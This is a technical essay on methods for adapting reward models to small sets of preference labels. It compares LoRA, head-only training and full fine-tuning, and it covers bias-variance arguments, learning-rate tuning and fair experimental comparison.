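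Even the timing is less general than it looks, because the researchers reset the model before every test example, including examples from the same user. They did this because each example came with its own sample of four comparisons. A service could instead adapt the model once per user and store the result, which would spread the fine-tuning time over all of that user's later requests. It would then face the storage problem described earlier, though less severely with models as small as this study's, which have roughly 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

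The method first updates every parameter of a shared model on data from many users, and only then adapts a small set of weights to each person, so it is also not really an alternative to full fine-tuning.

Of the four studies, only the one by Sidahmed and colleagues reports the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the target data. They trained reward models from language models, using tens of thousands of comparisons or more. None of the four studies reports accuracy for the case that matters most here, updating all the parameters of an existing reward model on a few new comparisons. Full fine-tuning may well fail in this case, but the researchers assume this without testing it.

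### What a fair comparison needs

Published comparisons may not always start every method from the same model. Cai and colleagues tested their method with embeddings from an earlier and a later Skywork reward model, but apparently tested the baselines only with the earlier one. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by individual users, their method beat the Bradley–Terry baseline by 0.5 points with the earlier embeddings and by 0.9 with the later ones. Their headline improvement uses the later embeddings, so nearly half of the 0.9-point gain may be due to better embeddings.

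A fair comparison gives each method **the same labels**, including those used to choose settings or decide when to stop training. If a method trains on 100 comparisons but uses several hundred more to pick its learning rate, it has learned from more than 100 comparisons. Labels from other people or languages count too.

A fair comparison tunes the learning rate separately for each method. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, Sidahmed and colleagues found that the best learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, so a shared rate would have been far from the best for at least one of them.

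Their search may still have been unfair to full fine-tuning. On the harmlessness and Reddit summarisation data, its best learning rate was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. LoRA came out ahead on both datasets. On the other two datasets for which they list the search in detail, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning of the same model was inside the range they tried, and full fine-tuning came out ahead. Four datasets are too few to rule out coincidence, but on the first two the search should have continued to lower learning rates until results got worse.

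Lin and colleagues list a single learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for adapting their larger reward model, and apparently used the same procedure for the standard baseline. A meta-trained model may need only small changes, while a baseline with a newly added head needs much larger ones. Both models made about 40 passes over the 100 comparisons, far more than the one or two usual with large datasets.

Sidahmed and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, which their results suggest could be large. On the Reddit data, LoRA scored 77.2%, 79.7%, 77.3% and 77.0% at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16, against 78.7% for full fine-tuning. Since accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with rank, the 79.7%, the only LoRA score above full fine-tuning, may be partly luck. Keeping the best of several seeds, as Stiennon and colleagues did, is sensible for someone who needs one good reward model, but in a comparison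 it favours whichever method gets more attempts. Reporting the average and the spread avoids this, as Cai and colleagues did over 20 random splits of the users, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues over three seeds.

Multitask training, which means training jointly on all the available tasks, is the natural control for meta-learning because the two can use the same data and differ only in how they use it. Lin and colleagues create this baseline by setting the inner-loop learning rate to zero. With 100 comparisons, multitask training accounted for about 15 of the 17 points by which meta-learning beat the target-only baseline in French, but for none of the gain in Indonesian. The target-only baseline alone would not have shown this difference, yet it is the only baseline in their RLHF results for the larger BLOOM model.

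Their multitask baseline also uses LoRA. The corresponding test of full fine-tuning would update every parameter, first on the other languages or people together and then on the target comparisons.

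## Why can changing fewer parameters work better when labels are few?

A set of comparisons reflects what people prefer, but it also reflects chance. Chance affects which pairs people happened to see and how they judged the close ones. Training cannot separate preference from chance, and the more freely it can change the model, the more the model fits the chance part. A method that can change only a few parameters fits less of it, but may be unable to express the new preference. Error from fitting chance is called variance, and error from being unable to express the right answer is called bias. More labels reduce variance but not bias, so the best method depends on how many labels there are.

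### What each free direction costs

Even an ideal reward model has some loss, because people are inconsistent. The excess loss is the amount by which a trained model's average loss on new pairs exceeds that minimum. Suppose that training can move the parameters in d independent directions, that some setting within reach gives the true choice probabilities, and that training finds the best fit to n labels. If n is much larger than d, the expected excess loss is about

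d / (2n).

Near the best setting of the parameters, the loss is shaped like a bowl. Missing the bottom by a distance e, in a direction where the bowl has curvature c, raises the loss by ½ce². With n labels, the average squared error in that direction is about 1/(cn), because the bottom of a steeper bowl is easier to locate. Substituting this for e² cancels the curvature and gives an average increase of about 1/(2n). Each direction in which the parameters are free to move therefore adds about the same amount to the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the new preference.

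A restricted method has fewer directions to fit but may not be able to reach the true probabilities. Its excess loss is roughly b + d/(2n), where d is the number of directions, n is the number of labels, and b is a fixed error equal to the excess loss of the best setting the method can reach.

Theory specific to preference learning gives the same rate, though not the factor of one half. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove that if only k of the d features matter, the best possible rate for the squared error in the margins is k log(d/k)/n. Without that assumption, the error was already known to shrink no faster than d/n in the worst case. For a reward head with 4,096 weights of which 10 matter, sparsity replaces the 4,096 in d/n with about 60, ignoring constants. The developer doesn't have to know which 10 matter, and the logarithmic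 factor comes from having to identify them. These results assume fixed features, so they cover training a head on a frozen backbone but not full fine-tuning.

### Where the curves cross

Take one method with 200 free directions and no fixed error, and another with 5 directions and a fixed error of 0.02:

| Labels | 200 directions, b = 0 | 5 directions, b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.0225 |
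| 4,875 | 0.0205 | 0.0205 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The curves cross at about 4,900 labels. For scale, suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair. A model that predicted 60 to 40 would have an excess loss of about 0.02, and one that had learned nothing and predicted 50 to 50 would have 0.08. At 1,000 labels, then, the flexible method would do slightly worse than the model that had learned nothing, while the restricted method would be usefully accurate. At 20,000 labels, the flexible method has a quarter of the restricted method's excess loss, and further labels hardly help the restricted method.

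The crossing point is the difference in directions divided by 2b, so it depends heavily on the fixed error b. It would fall from 19,500 labels at b = 0.005 to 975 at b = 0.1. A developer rarely knows b in advance, but can train both methods on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the labels, and see which one is still improving on held-out pairs.

The formula fails when labels are very scarce. For 200 directions and 100 labels, it gives an excess loss of 1.0, which is higher than the total loss of 0.69 for a model that scores all responses equally. With fewer labels than directions, the result depends on where training starts and when it stops.

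### The fixed error in real reward models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models on a two-billion-parameter language model with three amounts of data. One version trained only a small head on a frozen backbone. The other also adapted the backbone, though in the main experiments it did so with LoRA and not full fine-tuning. The table gives pairwise accuracy, with the frozen version before the slash:

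| Training pairs | Held-out pairs from the same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |

On pairs from the same source, fifty times as much data improved the frozen version by only 1.6 points, as expected when much of a model's error is fixed and more data can't reduce it. The adapted version improved by 6.0 points. It was already ahead at 8,000 pairs, so if the frozen version ever does better on familiar data, it does so with fewer pairs than Yang and colleagues tried.

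The other two columns show results on prompts and responses unlike those in training. The frozen version scored higher once, by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment after training on 8,000 pairs. That benchmark has only about 220 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance.

The size of the fixed error also depends on the preference. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied models that score text about images. With 15,000 pairs labelled by AI, a head with 2,048 parameters on a frozen two-billion-parameter backbone reached 54.4% on the five benchmark categories they consider informative. Updating everything except the image encoder reached 61.3%. But when they trained a head to prefer a true caption to a copy with an altered detail, such as a red fence turned blue, freezing the backbone did not hurt performance, evidently because its vectors already encode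 details like the fence's colour. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the seven-point gap is substantial.

### Why the parameter count is the wrong number

In the formula, d should be the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which random variation in the labels can shift the model's scores. For full fine-tuning, this is far smaller than the number of parameters. Setting d to eight billion parameters, with 5,000 labels, would give an absurd excess loss of 800,000.

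A large number of trainable parameters doesn't guarantee a close fit to the training data. In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million parameters, or about 125 per training pair, ranked only 60–61% of its 8,000 training pairs correctly after three epochs. Overfitting can't explain this result, but too little training, noisy labels or the heavily compressed frozen backbone might.

The data themselves limit the effective dimension. Each gradient is a weighted sum with one term per pair, so with plain gradient descent 100 pairs can push the parameters in at most 100 independent directions at any step. Yao and colleagues likewise find that their lower bound depends on the number of independent directions among the training pairs, not the number of features.

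Small steps and early stopping reduce the effective dimension further. Training soon gets close to the best fit in directions that strongly affect the loss on many pairs, but barely moves in weak directions. If training covers a fraction f of the distance to the best fit in some direction, random noise in the labels adds only f² times as much error as it would at the best fit. The effective dimension is the sum of f² over all directions. Suppose there are 50 strong directions, in which each step covers 10% of the remaining distance, and 10,000 weak ones, in which it covers 0.01%. After 50 steps, f is about 0.995 in the strong directions and 0.005 in the weak ones, so the effective dimension is about 50. Training the same model for 5,000 steps raises it to about 1,600.

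So full fine-tuning with few steps is also a restricted method, and it has its own fixed error because it misses whatever part of the new preference lies in the weak directions. It works well if the old model is already close to what the new people want. Long training on a small dataset, like the 40 passes over 100 comparisons in the multilingual study, removes much of the protection that comes from taking few steps.

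Li and colleagues give an example of how the starting point matters when data are scarce. They trained heads on pairs labelled by automatic checks. With 2,400 pairs and a four-billion-parameter backbone, a new head scored 61.6% on a benchmark, while one that started from an earlier trained head scored 69.0%. With 3,462 pairs and a smaller backbone, the two kinds of head scored within 0.3 points of each other. The earlier head was already good at the benchmark, so part of the 7.4-point gap probably comes from skill that the second head kept.

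Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared how the two methods change the weight matrices of language models. A matrix stretches its inputs most along certain directions. Full fine-tuning adjusted these directions slightly, whereas LoRA often added strong new ones. Full fine-tuning therefore stayed closer to the original in this respect, even though it trains far more parameters. The effective rank of each update, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, could not explain how differently the two methods behaved. A low parameter count or a low rank is therefore only a rough guide to how restricted a method is.

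### Intrinsic dimension

If a good solution exists close to the starting model, a few well-chosen directions might be enough to reach it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that even randomly chosen directions often are. They trained only a short list of d numbers and used a fixed random projection P to turn that list into a change in every parameter:

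new parameters = original parameters + P(the d numbers).

They repeated this for many values of d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The language model RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers for a task with about 3,700 examples, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar task with 363,000 examples. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer, and the number also fell as pretraining continued. A better-trained model seems to already make more of the useful distinctions, so a new task takes less adjustment.

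This makes an example with 200 directions plausible, but 90% is a lenient standard for reward models. If full fine-tuning reaches 72% pairwise accuracy, 90% of that is 64.8%. Since guessing gives 50%, a model at 64.8% loses about a third of full fine-tuning's gain over chance. Matching full fine-tuning could take many more directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not test reward models, and learning a new group's preferences could take more or fewer directions than learning to judge paraphrases.

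They also prove that the gap between training error and error on new data is at most of order √(d/n), however many parameters the full model has. The proof applies only to training within the d random directions. They note that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space, although their experiments seem to fit this.

### Feature distortion and head-first training

Full fine-tuning can also damage a model in a way that choosing more carefully when to stop training doesn't prevent. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this damage feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. It happens when a good backbone is fine-tuned with a poor head, such as one with random weights.

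A tiny model shows the mechanism. Its backbone computes one feature, quality, as 1 × politeness + 1 × accuracy, and its head multiplies quality by a number v. The correct score equals quality, so v should be 1, but it starts at 0. The training answers differ only in politeness.

- Training only the head raises v to 1. The model is now right about politeness and also about accuracy, which it never saw vary.
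- Training everything raises v and the politeness weight together, until their product is 1. With squared error and tiny steps, they end at about 0.79 and 1.27. The accuracy weight is still 1, because no training answer gave a reason to change it, so accuracy now counts for only 0.79 in the score.

The second model fits its training data perfectly, but it wrongly scores an answer that is 0.9 units more polite higher than one that is 1 unit more accurate. Early stopping does not help, because v never exceeds 0.79 during training.

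The remedy is to train the head alone first and then the whole network. In the tiny model, v is already right when full training begins, so it changes nothing. In general, training the head first leaves smaller errors, so the backbone changes less.

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on image classification, testing both on images like those in training and on ten sets of different images:

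| Procedure | Average accuracy on similar images | Average accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The training sets had from 20,000 to over a million images, so distortion is not limited to small datasets. Even when the researchers used the different images to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely copied the training images, which fits the theory.

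*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the explanation to text classifiers built on the kind of network that language models use. Besides reducing the errors, training the head first makes its weights larger. Small changes in the backbone's vectors then have a big effect on the output, so the backbone needs to change less to fit the labels. However, the predicted probabilities can become too extreme. Dividing all the outputs by a constant fixes this, and would not change a reward model's rankings.

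There is less evidence for reward models. Yang and colleagues attribute their 8,000-pair result on HHH-Alignment to feature distortion, but they did not try head-first training. Their method keeps the language model's original output layer and adds a second loss that trains the network to keep generating text while it learns to score. With 8,000 pairs, it reached 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8% on the three tests, better than both the frozen and the adapted version on each. This suggests that preserving the backbone's features helps, although the extra loss could also be helping in some other way.

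Full fine-tuning is probably less likely to distort the backbone's features when a developer starts from an existing reward model, unless the new people want something quite different. For example, a head that rewards long answers is a poor starting point for people who want short ones. Training that head alone for a while before updating the backbone takes little compute and seems worth trying.

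A more cautious choice is to freeze the backbone. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this for a reward model that has to keep up with a changing policy, partly to save computation. The paper also argues that the backbone has already learned general features from huge amounts of text, whereas the head depends entirely on preference data. The drawback is that the fixed error will be large if those features don't capture what the new people care about.

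### A direct test on synthetic data

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, compared a restricted method with fine-tuning as the number of labels grew. Their method trains many heads on one shared network, then uses the new labels only to weight the heads. In their artificial task, each input was a list of five numbers. In the original training data, the numbers were either all between 0 and 1 (label 1) or all between −1 and 0 (label 0). The new task allowed any mixture of signs, and a randomly chosen straight boundary separated the two labels.

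The original data don't determine how to classify inputs with mixed signs, so heads that all fit those data can disagree about the new inputs. A few new labels are enough to identify the heads closest to the new boundary. Reweighting the heads was more accurate than fine-tuning when labels were few, but fine-tuning was more accurate when there were more. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between bias and variance.

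Some of the bias follows from the set-up. If each of the boundary's five weights is equally likely to be positive or negative, all five are positive with probability 1/32. In nearly all other cases, the new task contradicts some of the original labels. Heads that all fit the original labels agree on those inputs, so no weighting of them can give the new answer. But the two original regions make up only a sixteenth of the new inputs, so most of the fixed error probably comes from the heads being too similar outside those regions.

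The experiment confirms that the curves can cross, but gives little indication of where they would cross for a reward model with billions of parameters. How much the heads vary also limits the method on real data. On four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark in which the inputs change between training and testing, reweighting did no better than weighting every head equally. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of their heads had learned what those tasks needed.

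## How do low-rank adapters compare with full fine-tuning for reward models?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between training only the reward head and training the whole model. It changes how the backbone processes text, but trains well under 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. In Google's comparison, the most direct one on reward models, LoRA and full fine-tuning usually scored within about two points of each other. Later work on other kinds of models suggests that gaps of this size depend more on the learning rate and on chance than on the method.

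### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

new matrix = W + (α/r) × BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r is usually small, and the constant α sets the scale of the correction. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the backbone behaves exactly as before.

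In a rank-1 adapter, A computes one weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, and B adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that sum. If the sum is large when a Korean legal answer cites a repealed law, the adapter can push the output in a direction that later layers and the head turn into a lower score. A rank-8 adapter has eight such sums, each with its own output vector.

At rank 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries. W has 16.8 million, so LoRA trains about 0.4% as many numbers. For a whole model, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a count of 0.70 billion trainable parameters at rank 256 on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. Rank 8 would need 1/32 of that, or about 22 million. By the same memory arithmetic as before, this gives:

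| For a model with 8 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 8 billion | about 22 million |
| Training memory before activations | 128 GB | about 16.4 GB |
| Storage for each adapted version | 16 GB | about 44 MB |

A thousand personal adapters would take about 44 GB, compared with 16 TB for a thousand full copies. A server can keep one backbone in memory and apply a different adapter for each user. A developer who needs only one version can add the adapter's update BA to the original weights W once. The reward model then runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

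LoRA saves less computation than memory. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to find the matrix's own gradient. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr for its thin matrices, where r is the rank. At rank 8 and N = 4,096, the total is 67% of the cost of full fine-tuning. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds computation during training. By this arithmetic, that would be true only if the rank exceeded N/6, or about 680.

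### The Google comparison

Sidahmed and colleagues trained reward models from three sizes of Google's language model PaLM 2, called XXS, XS and S. They put adapters only on the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, so LoRA trained less than 0.1% of the large model's parameters. Three of the tasks use preference pairs: harmlessness, helpfulness (based on Reddit votes) and summaries of Reddit posts. In the fourth, UI automation, the reward model evaluates actions on a phone screen. These are the accuracies for PaLM 2 S, with the average over the four tasks added:

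| Setting | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation | UI automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 | 82.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 | 81.2 |

LoRA at rank 4 ties with full fine-tuning on average, and the paper's summary uses the rank 4 results for the three text tasks. For UI automation, the summary lists LoRA at 91.8%, which matches none of the four ranks. The average across the four ranks is 82.0, which is 0.9 points below full fine-tuning. If the researchers chose rank 4 because it scored best, the summary slightly overstates LoRA's performance.

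Rank has a more uneven effect on harmlessness than on the Reddit data, with accuracy falling from 79.1% at rank 8 to 75.0% at rank 16. This 4.1-point drop is larger than any gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the table. It probably comes from chance or from the training settings, because a rank-16 adapter can make any correction that a rank-8 one can.

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA gets closer to full fine-tuning as models grow. The next table shows LoRA's accuracy minus that of full fine-tuning, using for each task a rank that they tested at all three sizes:

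| Task and rank | XXS | XS | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, rank 8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness, rank 4 | −2.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Summarisation, rank 4 | −2.2 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| UI automation, rank 4 | +1.4 | +1.1 | −1.9 |

With the smallest model, LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning on all three text tasks, including summarisation (73.2% against 75.4%). The text tasks broadly support the claim that model size matters, but UI automation shows the opposite trend. On questions about images, LoRA scored 0.6 to 1.2 points below full fine-tuning at all five ranks, even with a capable model, Gemini Pro. Size may matter, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

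The savings from LoRA are clearer. On the four tasks in the tables, LoRA needed 43% to 56% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and trained 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. On the image task, it needed 74% of the memory and was only 1.15 times as fast. Both methods took a similar number of steps. The memory saving is much smaller than the parameter counts would lead one to expect, probably because LoRA still has to store activations for the backward pass. Cutting computation to 67% would make training at most 1.5 times as fast, so the larger speed-ups must have another cause as well. One possibility is that chips sharing the training work have far fewer gradients to exchange.

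The study also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training policies, but used the same reward model for both. It therefore doesn't show whether a LoRA reward model produces policies as good as those from a fully fine-tuned reward model, which is what a developer would most want to know.

Later reward model papers offer little evidence from matched comparisons. Yang and colleagues did one larger run with full fine-tuning, which scored 87.0 on RewardBench against 79.5 for their best LoRA model, but it also used a different language model and dataset. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes reward models trained on 35,000 to 175,000 preference pairs with rank-16 adapters. It justifies LoRA by its lower resource use and lower risk of forgetting, not by higher accuracy.

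### The learning rate can decide the result

In the most careful recent comparison, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe. Like a reward model, such a classifier can be a language model with a small head, but it judges single texts instead of pairs. The models had about 400 million parameters, and the training set had 29,095 examples. The rank-16 adapters had 8.1 million parameters and covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices (feed-forward layers process each token separately). The researchers trained each version with 15 random seeds and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

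The researchers first used conventional learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. On an encoder, a model that reads the whole text in both directions, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. They then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and compared the rates on separate validation examples. The best rate for each method was a quarter of the conventional one. At these rates, with 15 seeds each, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% confidence interval for LoRA's lead ran from about 0 to 0.75 points, well inside the two-point margin they had set in advance for treating the methods as equivalent.

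LoRA was far more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. On the validation examples, LoRA scored 83.6% at the conventional rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning was within 0.2 points of its best score at the conventional rate and reached 83.2% at five times that rate. A comparison that uses one preset rate per method can therefore put LoRA at a disadvantage, even if both rates look reasonable.

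Most reward models are built on decoders, which read text from left to right. Alderete and colleagues also tested a decoder with a head, and full fine-tuning beat low-rank adapters by 2.75 points at the conventional learning rates. They did not repeat the learning rate search for the decoder. Given the encoder result, tuning would probably shrink this gap too, but the tie at tuned rates was on an encoder, which is less relevant to reward models.

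Their repeated runs also help in interpreting the Google results. At the conventional learning rates, LoRA's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds, against 0.4 for full fine-tuning. If reward models vary as much, the difference between one LoRA run and one full fine-tuning run would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points at those rates, or about 0.9 with both rates tuned. Most of the gaps in the Google study are no larger than twice the smaller figure, so single runs are not enough to establish them.

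Other comparisons with repeated runs have found a small advantage for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which both methods used the same training procedure, with 10 to 20 seeds each. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. It is quite plausible that LoRA does slightly worse on some tasks, but a difference that small can't be distinguished from noise in the Google study's averages.

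Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate for 14 language models and found that LoRA's was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. The ratio was also 10 in the encoder experiment, although both rates were lower than usual. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, Thinking Machines suggests a ratio closer to 15, but calls its evidence anecdotal. This may apply to reward models, because one pass through 5,000 new pairs takes only 20 to 40 steps at common batch sizes.

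The scale of the correction also matters. Alderete and colleagues multiplied BA by 16, whereas the usual α of 32 would give a multiplier of 2 at rank 16. At the same learning rate, their larger multiplier makes the first updates about eight times as large, which may partly explain why their conventional rate was too high for LoRA. A learning rate copied from one paper is not much use without the same rank and α.

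Many LoRA variants are said to improve on the original, but some of the gains may come from hyperparameter tuning. He et al. ran over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on text and image tasks. The learning rate affected results more than the other settings, and plain LoRA with good settings matched or beat most variants.

The full fine-tuning baseline can also be badly tuned. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that LoRA with an adjusted scale beat full fine-tuning in several tests. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9 on reasoning benchmarks before training, 54.7 after the adjusted LoRA and 41.4 after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning evidently damaged the model in this test, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better.

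### How much a small adapter can learn

Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, mostly on written answers to instructions and reasoning problems. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The researchers think an adapter learns less efficiently once the data contain more information than it can hold. Earlier research had found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, and text contains roughly one bit per token.

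Preference labels contain much less information than text. A label only records which of two responses a person preferred, so it carries at most one bit, however long the responses are. The 92,000 comparisons in the Reddit summarisation dataset therefore carry at most 92,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters, far more than enough to store them. At two bits per parameter, a rank-8 adapter could store even the labels for the 26 million pairs in the final Skywork dataset. This is consistent with the Google study, which found no clear benefit from higher ranks.

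Thinking Machines found a similar result in reinforcement learning, where rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on maths problems. Each answer receives a single reward, which, like a preference label, provides about one bit. But this result concerns policies. For reward models, having enough capacity to store every label doesn't guarantee that an adapter can learn the rule behind the labels, which might require changes in more directions than a low rank allows.

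Adapter capacity can become a problem when the training signal is text. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on programming and maths, using about 100,000 prompts with answers or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. According to Alderete and colleagues, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both settings, and rank 256 caught up only on the prompts with answers. At one bit per token, 20 billion tokens contain far more information than a typical adapter can store. A developer who trains a reward model on preference labels alone is unlikely to reach this limit, but one who first teaches it a new subject from plain text might.

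With very few labels, a high rank could be harmful. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes a model that places texts expressing the same preference close together. Its training used the Bradley–Terry loss on only 750 examples, for 46 steps. Average accuracy over 11 datasets changed with rank as follows:

| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

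The paper attributes the drop to higher ranks adding more free parameters than 750 examples can constrain, in line with the earlier argument about bias and variance. But the researchers set α to three times the rank and kept the other settings fixed. By Thinking Machines' analysis, the average first update then grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 64 it is about 16 times as large as at rank 4. Overly large steps could therefore have caused the drop. Each rank also had only one run. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank would show which explanation is right.

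Where the adapters go can matter more than their rank. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even when both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no gain. Google put adapters only on the attention matrices, so LoRA might have done better in its experiments with a different placement, but nobody appears to have checked this on the same reward models.

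LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew when Thinking Machines trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches. A developer who used the Skywork team's final batch size of 10,240 pairs might therefore lose accuracy by switching to LoRA, but one with only a few thousand pairs would use small batches anyway.

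### Equal accuracy with different weights

Two models with the same test accuracy can still treat other inputs differently. LoRA often gives a weight matrix strong new directions, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. They counted a direction as an intruder if it was among the ten strongest in the tuned matrix and dissimilar to every direction in the original one.

LoRA training produced intruder dimensions in the language model LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. The difference also appeared in six classification tasks on which LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally accurate.

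To test whether intruder dimensions affect behaviour, the researchers weakened only the strongest one in each matrix. In one model trained on maths, cutting its strength to 30% reduced test accuracy by only 0.1% but removed a third of the damage that training had done to unrelated abilities. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the damage worse. The intruder dimensions therefore caused part of the damage while contributing little to the new skill. LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in most of these single-task tests, but its performance deteriorated faster when the researchers trained on six tasks in turn and merged each adapter into the model before starting the next task.

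LoRA does not inevitably produce intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues found more of them at high learning rates, and fewer when α was twice the rank than when it was fixed at 8, though test accuracy was nearly the same for both choices of α. *VeFA* (2025) confirms that LoRA produces intruder dimensions on a set of language classification tasks, but finds that their number in a layer poorly predicts how much of the update they account for. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) gives a formula for how strong an update must be before they appear, which was accurate to within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers. Using this formula to limit each layer's update reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, with no loss in performance on the task it was trained for.

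These experiments used classifiers and text generators, so they do not show that LoRA reward models have the same problem. If LoRA reward models do have it, pairwise accuracy on familiar responses might not reveal it. Optimizing a policy for high reward would then produce new responses, which two reward models might rank differently even if they agreed on the test pairs.

Policies trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can also differ despite nearly equal scores. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions, with another language model grading its answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, LoRA scored 0.295 and full fine-tuning 0.296 on a separate medical benchmark, but the LoRA policy's answers were less than half as long. With a combination of two graders, full fine-tuning scored 0.330 and LoRA 0.295.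 The GPT-4o-mini result may mean that LoRA policies are less prone to padding their answers, but it isn't evidence of how LoRA would affect the grader, which was never trained.

### When LoRA is likely to match full fine-tuning

The evidence for LoRA is strongest when a developer has tens or hundreds of thousands of preference pairs and a model at least as large as PaLM 2 S. It is less clear whether LoRA does worse on small models. It fell short of full fine-tuning on text with the smallest PaLM 2, but matched it on a 400-million-parameter encoder once both learning rates were tuned. The PaLM 2 gaps could therefore be due to tuning as much as model size.

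There is less evidence on which method works better with only a few hundred preference pairs. The bias-variance argument supports limiting how much the model can change, but full fine-tuning for a few small steps also does this. Neither the Google study nor the prompt-safety comparison adapted an existing reward model to such a small set, so a developer should try both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, and keep some pairs for testing.

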